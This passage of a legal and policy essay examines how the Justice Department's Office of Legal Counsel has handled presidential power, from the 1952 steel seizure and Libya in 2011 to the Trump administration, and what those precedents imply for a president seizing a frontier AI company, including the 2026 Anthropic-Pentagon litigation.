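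The published record probably makes the office look more compliant than it is. When its lawyers tell an official informally that a plan is illegal, he often drops it and nobody writes an opinion. The best-known refusal became public only because the argument grew so bitter. In March 2004 Goldsmith and other senior officials would not approve part of a secret surveillance program, and the White House went ahead with its own counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. The dispute shows that the office can stop a president, but Bush backed down only when the officials prepared to resign. Johnsen (2007), a former acting head of OLC, called the episode the most dramatic of the recent troubles at the Justice Department.

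### How Obama got a different answer on Libya

American forces began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Congress had not authorized the bombing. In an opinion dated April 1, OLC advised that Obama could act alone because the operation served important national interests and was too limited to count as a war in the constitutional sense.

The remaining issue was the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. The deadline was May 20. By then NATO was leading the campaign, and the United States was mainly supplying refueling and surveillance, though it was still firing missiles from drones.

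Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, thought the American role in Libya still amounted to hostilities, so Obama had to end it or scale it back. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Attorney General Eric Holder agreed with her. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought the operation could continue as it was, and Obama sided with them. The reporter Charlie Savage disclosed the split in the *New York Times* in June 2011 and wrote that presidents very rarely override OLC.

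The White House also changed the usual procedure, in which OLC collects the agencies' views and then issues a binding answer. It instead asked several lawyers, including Krass, for their views informally and let the president choose among them. Krass never issued a formal opinion that Obama would have had to overrule in writing.

Koh gave a serious defense of the decision to a Senate committee on June 28. He argued that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate and the military means were modest. Congress had not defined "hostilities," so the question was open to argument. But his reading would let a president indefinitely bomb a country that could not hit back, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to limit wars that Congress has not approved.

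Obama heard the objection before he decided, from the people whose job was to make it. In that respect the system may have worked better for him than for Truman. But he could choose the answer he preferred at little legal risk. Ten members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing. A president who chose among legal opinions in the same way before seizing a company could not count on such a dismissal, because the owners would plainly have standing.

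He might also look outside the government for his second lawyer. In August 2026 OLC concluded that executive privilege, a president's claim to keep his communications confidential, can cover his talks with private advisers. A president could ask a friend whether a seizure was legal and rely on the opinion if Congress asked what the friend had said. *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) examines what the opinion would mean for investigations by Congress.

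### What OLC has done with Youngstown

On October 16, 1974, while working on her history of the steel seizure, Marcus telephoned Leon Ulman, a deputy head of OLC. He told her that *Youngstown* rarely affected the office's advice to presidents. Its lawyers knew of the case, but it did not settle questions for them. Nixon had resigned only two months earlier, after the courts used *Youngstown* against him in the fight over his tapes.

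The remark comes from a single phone call, and Marcus paraphrased it almost thirty years later. But her explanation for it is persuasive. The nine justices wrote seven opinions in *Youngstown*, so the result of a later case depends heavily on whether the Court sees the president's act as foreign affairs, national security or ordinary domestic business. A lawyer who wants to approve an act can usually find a way to call it foreign affairs or national security.

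The limited later evidence mostly fits what Ulman said. Clarke and Epps (2025), one of whom worked at OLC until 2023, note that scholars have not broadly surveyed the tools the executive branch uses to shape constitutional law.

OLC does cite *Youngstown* on domestic matters. In the 1981 Justice Department opinion *Proposed Executive Order Entitled “Federal Regulation”*, it reviewed a draft order by President Ronald Reagan that gave the White House more control over federal regulations. OLC cited the case for the rule that a president may not direct agencies to cross limits set by Congress, and approved the order as generally within Reagan's authority.

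The office has followed the case much less closely on national security. Its August 2002 memo on interrogating prisoners argued that Congress could not restrict how a commander in chief questions enemy fighters, and did not mention *Youngstown*. The omission was striking because Jackson's lowest category covers presidential actions that conflict with a statute. John Yoo, who helped write the memo, later answered that OLC opinions under several administrations had treated Jackson's test as irrelevant to foreign affairs and national security. If he was right about those opinions, his defense confirms Ulman's remark. OLC withdrew the memo in 2004.

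In January 2006, by contrast, the Justice Department discussed Jackson's categories at length in defending the surveillance program. It put the program in the category where presidential power is greatest, arguing that Congress had authorized it by voting for force against al-Qaeda. Jackson's test had become a way to approve a program, and the lawyer's main task was to find a statute that could pass for permission.

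A seizure would be harder to fit into either pattern. It would take private property inside the United States, which the Supreme Court ruled on in *Youngstown* in 1952, so a memo that left out that case would be indefensible. OLC would more likely look for a statute. The Defense Production Act is an obvious place to start, and in March 2026 the office published an opinion on how an order under that act affects state law.

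### The Justice Department since 2025

Trump's allies returned to office in January 2025 determined to have more permissive lawyers. They had concluded that even very conservative appointees raised too many objections in his first term, according to The New York Times' *Trump Team Tightens Control Over Government Lawyers Who Might Say ‘No’*. Before the election, Russell Vought said his think tank was trying to build a "shadow Office of Legal Counsel" to get around such objections. Trump then made him budget director, the official who receives draft orders first under Kennedy's rules.

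In the first months of Trump's second term, the White House largely bypassed OLC. Lawyers from outside the Justice Department vetted orders during the transition, and some early orders do not appear to have had OLC's approval, according to Executive Functions' *The Trump Executive Orders as “Radical Constitutionalism”*. Goldsmith writes that newsletter with Robert Bauer, who had helped Obama get around OLC on Libya. Goldsmith told the *New York Times* in April 2025 that cutting out the office was "designed to ensure that the president can do whatever he wants," according to Executive Functions' *In the Media*.

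The Senate confirmed Gaiser to lead OLC on July 30, 2025. By October 2026, OLC's roughly two dozen lawyers had approved some of Trump's most disputed actions, several of which courts later struck down, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026). Ludwig reports that Gaiser's office produced the opinion behind military strikes on boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs. The strikes have killed more than 200 people, and human rights groups call them extrajudicial executions.

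The opinion on presidential records may be the most worrying for anyone who hopes OLC would take *Youngstown* seriously. The office normally follows Supreme Court precedent, but in that opinion it broke with it. Christopher Fonzone, who led OLC under President Joe Biden, called the break "astonishing," according to Law&Crime.

The rest of the department has lost many of the people who might have objected. Thousands of career employees have gone. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi fired Joseph Tirrell, the career lawyer who headed the department's ethics office. Her letter cited only the president's constitutional powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi Fires Her Personal Ethics Chief as DOJ Purge Continues* (2025). Peter Keisler, a senior official in Bush's Justice Department, called the wider changes "completely unprecedented" in OPB's *How the Trump administration erased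 centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026). After the midterms, the heads of three divisions announced their resignations, according to ABC News' *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny* (2026).

The table lists the posts that would matter most in a seizure.

| Post | Part in a seizure | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House counsel | Advises the president directly | Will Scharf, whose appointment Trump announced in August |
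| Attorney general | Approves the order; can overrule OLC | Todd Blanche, confirmed in August |
| Head of OLC | Gives the opinion and reviews the draft | T. Elliot Gaiser, with a judicial nomination stalled in the Senate |
| Head of the Civil Division | Defends the order in the trial court | The confirmed head has resigned; temporary leadership |
| Head of the National Security Division | Supports any claim about security | The confirmed head has resigned; temporary leadership |

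Unlike Truman in April 1952, Trump has a confirmed attorney general. The Senate confirmed Blanche, who had been acting attorney general since April 2, according to Russo (2026) in *Senate Confirms Blanche as AG, 50–49*. The department now lacks confirmed officials at lower levels, including the head of the Civil Division, the successor to the Claims Division that Holmes Baldridge led. A temporary head might well have to defend a seizure within hours, against some of the best lawyers a large company can hire.

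If Trump asked OLC to approve a seizure, there is perhaps a three in four chance that it would find a way to approve it. It has already approved a great deal. The main uncertainties are whether Gaiser would insist that a statute authorize the seizure and whether the White House would wait for his answer.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the current practice argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the elected president, not his lawyers. In their view, a lawyer who blocks a policy because he finds the legal argument only weak is making a decision that belongs to the president. Vought said he did not want Trump to lose time to Oval Office fights over legality. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted lawyers who give sound advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks." Bondi told the department's lawyers that their job was to "zealously advance, protect and defend" the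 president's policies, according to PBS.

They can also fairly say that Trump did not start this. Kennedy made his brother attorney general. Obama bypassed OLC on Libya, and Goldsmith wrote in 2015 that officials sought the office's advice much less than before, especially on national security, according to Just Security's *The Real Decline of OLC*. The office is still active and not wholly secretive, since it published at least 20 opinions between January and early November 2026. And if it gets the law wrong, the people affected can sue, as the historians did over the presidential records.

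The constitutional argument is right that the decision belongs to the president. He may overrule his lawyers, and some legal risks are worth taking. But he can weigh a risk only if somebody tells him about it, and an adviser chosen for not being a roadblock is less likely to do so. It is proper for lawyers to defend an order zealously in court, but before the president signs it, he needs someone to tell him how the other side will attack it and what happens if he loses.

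Relying on the courts is reasonable when they can undo the damage quickly. It works less well for a seizure, because a new manager can change a lot in a company before a judge rules, and some of those changes would be irreversible. Truman's lawyers also expected to have time before a ruling, and they had three weeks.

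## What does the 1952 misjudgment warn about seizing an AI company?

The steel case shows that a president can be right about an emergency and still lose in court, because the courts will ask whether Congress authorized him to respond by taking private property. A president who seized a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models) without new legislation would probably lose for the same reason. But he might give up less by losing than Truman did, because a court can return a steel mill more easily than it can recover a copied AI model.

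No president has seized an AI company. But by early December 2026, the federal government owned shares in dozens of companies, President Donald Trump had talked about taking stakes in AI companies, and the Defense Department had threatened to make one of them supply its model on the government's terms.

### Shares, threats and two lawsuits

The government has acquired stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). It started with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company and became the largest shareholder. Much of that money came from grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking.

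In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies too, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He spoke of "a partnership in this revolution," Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies give the government 5 percent, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). On October 1, Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quoted Trump's still noncommittal answer to TIME magazine: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

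In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) also reported the threat to use the act.

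Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the changeover. Hegseth went ahead with the label instead of invoking the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. On September 25, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC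 v. United States Department of War*.

### What would count as a seizure

People often call any state control of AI companies "nationalization". *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review argues that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. The table separates six things the government might do to a company.

| Action | Example | Does the company agree? | Who runs it afterward? |
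|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or accepting shares | Intel in 2025; OpenAI's possible donation | Yes, perhaps under pressure | Its own managers |
| Regulation | President Joe Biden's order, since rescinded, that AI companies report on training and testing | No | Its own managers |
| Refusing to buy from it | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | No | Its own managers |
| Compelling it to supply a service | Hegseth's threat in February 2026 | No | Its own managers, under orders |
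| Compelling it to hand over shares | None known among AI companies | No | Depends on the size of the stake |
| Taking possession | The steel mills in 1952 | No | The government, perhaps through the same managers |

A company that sells or donates shares has little to sue over, even if it felt it had no choice. Intel was negotiating with a government that was holding money it had promised the company. Klaassen describes the equity stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy. That may be right as a judgment of policy, but it does not make the stakes seizures.

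Compelling a company to hand over shares would be much closer to what Truman did. The managers might keep their jobs, but the government would still be taking property from owners who had not agreed. Justice William Douglas's objection in the steel case, that only Congress can authorize a taking, would apply.

### How far courts defer in 2026

The most important recent ruling on emergency power is *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorize tariffs, as Hickey reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026). According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court held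 that the president's power under IEEPA to regulate imports in an emergency does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

The vote happened to be the same as in 1952, and the reasoning was similar. The case depended on what power Congress had granted, so a president could have persuaded every justice that the emergency was real and still lost. Trump was in a better position than Truman in one respect, because he could point to a statute that mentioned emergencies and imports.

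Trump's administration won the Anthropic case in Washington, where the judges deferred heavily to it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In April the same panel had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict.

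Lin considered much the same dispute and found the fear of sabotage baseless. The government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it, because undisputed evidence showed that it could not. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but wanted some evidence for its claims. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thought she had given too little weight to the risk of relying on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. But Thayer agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, whereas Holmes Baldridge claimed in 1952 that the courts could not restrain a president at all.

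The tariff ruling is probably a better guide to a seizure than the D.C. Circuit case, in which the government was acting as a customer and Congress had given it a power to exclude risky suppliers. Even Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another company's AI. The government needs little legal authority to stop buying a product, but it must show where it got the power to seize a company.

### An order to take possession

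Suppose a president decides that a frontier AI company cannot keep a foreign government from stealing its best model. He orders the secretary of commerce to take possession of the company. The chief executive stays on as the government's operating manager, as the steel companies' presidents did in 1952. Officials take control of the offices, the contracts for computing power and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computers run it. Congress has passed no new law, so the order cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, as Truman's did.

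The company would sue the secretary, as the steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, and this approach still works. When the government argued in the California case that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president, Lin cited *Youngstown* and replied that the relief was directed at the agencies carrying out his order.

The president's lawyers would want a statute, most likely the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that its main compulsory section gives the government two kinds of power. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does routinely, and can make companies accept contracts. It can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, a power officials have barely used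 since the Korean War.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the broader powers reach. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks the text does not let the government demand a product a company does not already supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk" on whether Hegseth could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without its contractual limits. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording favored the government on that question, but that forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would look much more like demanding a new product. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so he was not inclined to help the government, and his view that it had the stronger argument on the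 contractual limits deserves some weight.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) listed the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among the most promising laws that already reach frontier AI. They still thought a robust system for licensing and tracking AI models would almost certainly need new legislation. A seizure intrudes far more than a license, so it would presumably need legislation even more. The survey also predates the Supreme Court's narrow reading of IEEPA in the tariff case.

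These scholars wrote about oversight or about orders to supply a service, and no court has ruled on an order to take possession of an AI company. Any account of how the mistakes of 1952 would apply to such a seizure is therefore an inference.

### Counting friendly judges

Truman's staff took comfort that Democratic presidents had appointed the Court, but Truman's four appointees split evenly on the seizure. Trump appointed three of the justices who decided the tariff case. Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett voted against him and Brett Kavanaugh voted for him, according to Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*.

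Lawyers could count votes more carefully and still go wrong by treating the justices' votes as independent. Suppose they assume that the three tariff dissenters would support the seizure, so the president needs two of the other six votes. If each of the six has a 25 percent chance (an invented figure) of voting for him, independently of the others, he has about a 47 percent chance of getting at least two. But the six will read the same statutes and may well reach the same conclusion. If they always voted together, his chance would be only 25 percent. Treating the three dissenters as certain is also generous, because they were willing to read a statute broadly, and an order based on the Constitution alone would give them no statute to read.

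Appointments did predict the result better in the D.C. Circuit, where Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao. But after the argument in May, Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the panel appeared likely to rule against the Pentagon, while Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported nearly the reverse. If reporters who have just heard judges question both sides can't agree on the likely winner, a president's lawyers should not be confident of the outcome before anyone has sued.

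A government win before a three-judge panel may not last either. In three major cases since 2018, the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case.

### Reading old practice as permission

In the tariff case, the government cited President Richard Nixon's temporary tariffs of the early 1970s as a precedent, according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*. But the government lost, as Truman had after citing Franklin Roosevelt's seizures. A president seizing an AI company would have an even weaker history to cite, since the Supreme Court rejected Truman's seizure, the most famous of this kind.

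His lawyers might instead cite the government's recent stakes in 40 companies as evidence that the country now accepts government ownership. But a company's agreement to a sale doesn't show what the government could have taken by force. Many of the precedents that Truman's lawyers cited had the same weakness.

The agencies' broad reading of the Defense Production Act is a more tempting authority, and it resembles the attorneys general's opinions that impressed Truman's advisers. In both cases, officials wrote down what they thought the government could do, and hardly anyone challenged it. After enough years, such a reading can be mistaken for settled law. Biden's order on AI would not do much to support a seizure either, because it used a different part of the act, which lets the government collect information.

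### Expecting the courts to avoid the question

Truman's staff hoped that a judge would weigh the harm to each side and never rule on the constitutional question. A president's lawyers would have better reason to hope for that today. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion, which is close to what Truman's staff wanted from Judge Pine.

They could also cite *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 case about closing the Philadelphia naval shipyard. The Supreme Court refused to review whether the president had followed the base-closure law's procedures, and held that a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, two panels of the D.C. Circuit relied on *Dalton* to give the Trump administration big victories in *Global Health Council v. Trump* and *NTEU v. Vought*.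 A critic writing for Notice & Comment argued that judges were stretching *Dalton* to shut out constitutional claims it was never meant to cover.

*Dalton* also hurt Anthropic. The company argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim, though she ruled for the company on almost everything else. She found that Anthropic had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution gives him. Her ruling should not encourage anyone planning a seizure, because a president plausibly has some authority of his own over which software his agencies use, while any such authority over a private company's property is much harder to find.

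*Dalton* would help a president least in defending an order like Truman's. In *Dalton*, the Court distinguished the steel seizure because Truman's lawyers had said they were not relying on any statute. A president's lawyers may keep the constitutional question out of court by naming a statute, but then they have to show that it covers a seizure. If they don't name one, they have to defend the seizure against *Youngstown*.

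A judge might also rule against the president without using *Youngstown*. Lin relied on the First Amendment, and her best evidence was online posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. The four-page memorandum justifying the label came one business day after Hegseth announced his decision, and Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Truman also attacked the steel companies in his broadcast, but his staff had at least asked the Defense Department about the emergency before he acted. If a president seized a company he had been denouncing, its lawyers could argue that his stated reasons were a pretext, an argument the steel companies did not have.

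He would not have much time either. By August 27 Lin's preliminary injunction had been in force for more than five months, so she must have issued it within three weeks of the lawsuit. Judge Pine took about as long in 1952.

### What Congress has declined to grant

In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and refused. It has made no equally direct refusal about AI. Rozenshtein's main complaint is that Congress has set no substantive rules for military AI. In Jackson's terms, a president would have a stronger legal case if Congress had been silent than if it had refused him the power.

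The original Defense Production Act had a separate title on requisitioning property, which Congress let lapse in 1953, the year after *Youngstown*. Congress kept the powers to set priorities and allocate supplies. A government lawyer might argue today that the power to allocate "facilities" includes the power to occupy them. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress once granted a power to take property, in different words, and chose not to keep it. Justice Frankfurter made the same kind of argument from the history of the Taft-Hartley Act, and it would probably persuade a majority of the Court.

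The drafters would also have to make sure the remaining powers were still in force, since Rozenshtein said in February that the act's latest extension runs only through September 2026.

More recently, in 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, relying on an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their own work. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein notes that the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does give it some power to compel companies.

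An order that relied on the Constitution alone would have perhaps a one in ten chance of surviving in the Supreme Court. Citing the Defense Production Act might raise that to one in four. These are guesses based on a handful of rulings, and they would change if the country were under attack.

### Where the government is stronger than in 1952

A foreign government about to steal or misuse a powerful model would be more frightening than a steel shortage, and judges know less about AI than they did about steel mills. At the argument in May, Rao called AI models a "fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that they might not work as the government wanted. Judges this unsure of the technology will often accept the government's account of the danger.

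That would help a president less than he might expect, since the Court also accepted the danger in 1952 and still ruled against Truman. It would help more if he also had a statute. The best one may be section 18 of the military draft law, which is still in force and covers plants that default on military orders. The steel mills had not defaulted, but an AI company that openly refused an order clearly would have. Its lawyers would reply that Congress wrote the law for factories that make goods, and that access to a model is a service. The government might lose that argument, but its chances would be much better than if it relied on inherent power. To use section 18, it would have to place the order first and wait for the company to refuse.

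A government would also find it awkward to tell a court that the country could not do without a company it had recently excluded as untrustworthy. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he labeled it a threat.

The government's other advantage is that the company might not sue. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the government, might decide that it could not afford to sue. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic. Colorado Fuel and Iron also stayed out of court in 1952. If every threatened company made the same choice, the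 courts would never rule, and in twenty years the government's lawyers could cite the lack of lawsuits as evidence of accepted practice.

Anthropic sued within a week of receiving formal notice. Bloomberg Law put the company's value at $380 billion at the time, while its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. A company that large has more to lose from a seizure than from angering a customer, so it would almost certainly go to court.

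### What a court could not give back

Truman returned the steel mills on June 2 in much the same condition as he had taken them, and the same managers kept running them once the strike ended. The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That money was also recoverable in principle, because a court can order the government to refund it.

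Model weights differ from steel mills because the government could return them and keep a copy. Officials could make that copy before a judge had read the company's complaint. A judge could order them to delete it, but the company would have trouble checking that they had, especially if the copy was on a classified network. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it has delivered that model to the Pentagon's systems, and the same would presumably be true of a copy taken by force.

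The company's employees would be even harder to restore. Truman could count on the steelworkers to stay because they wanted a raise and had no better steel jobs to go to. AI researchers could resign and join a competitor immediately, and no court could order them back. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard stresses how fragile an AI lab is without tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down. jhallard is a newsletter writer, not a legal scholar, but this part of the problem is more about management than law.

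The loss of staff would hurt the government too. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace a Claude model, because it cannot update one the way a software company updates a program. If enough researchers left, the government would own a very good model that became outdated as competitors at home and abroad trained better ones. Seizing the leading company might therefore set the country back in AI, even if the president wanted to keep it ahead.

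All this gives the company a stronger case for stopping the seizure on the first night. To show harm that money could not repair, the steel companies had to point to a future wage increase, while an AI company could point to the copying of its most valuable secret. There is perhaps a four in five chance that a trial judge would order the government to stop at least the copying within a few days, but the copying might be finished by then.

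### A president who can afford to lose

When Truman lost the case, he also lost control of the steel mills. A president who wanted only a copy of an AI model could get one within hours and keep some of the benefit even after losing in court.

He might also want only leverage. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and Baker has observed that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes leverage enough. This was partly Truman's plan too, but the other side may not give way. The steel companies didn't, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms two days after he threatened it.

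A president can also prepare for defeat. Trump imposed replacement tariffs under a different trade law within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling, according to Leadership Now Project. Truman had the Taft-Hartley Act to fall back on and would not use it. A president who lost a case over an AI company could still stop buying from it, or place priority orders under the Defense Production Act if that power were in force. If those lesser powers would give him most of what he wanted, he would seem to have little reason to begin with a seizure.

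Truman's staff never seem to have worked out what would happen if they lost in court. A president's advisers today might underestimate the consequences of losing, reasoning that by then the government would have a copy of the model and the company would have learned to cooperate. They would be overlooking the researchers who had quit and the other AI companies, which would start planning for the next seizure. They would also be assuming that a judge who found that the government had copied a model illegally would only order it to leave the building. Judges can also order officials to delete a copy and hold them in contempt if they keep it, and the official at risk would be the secretary of commerce rather than the president.
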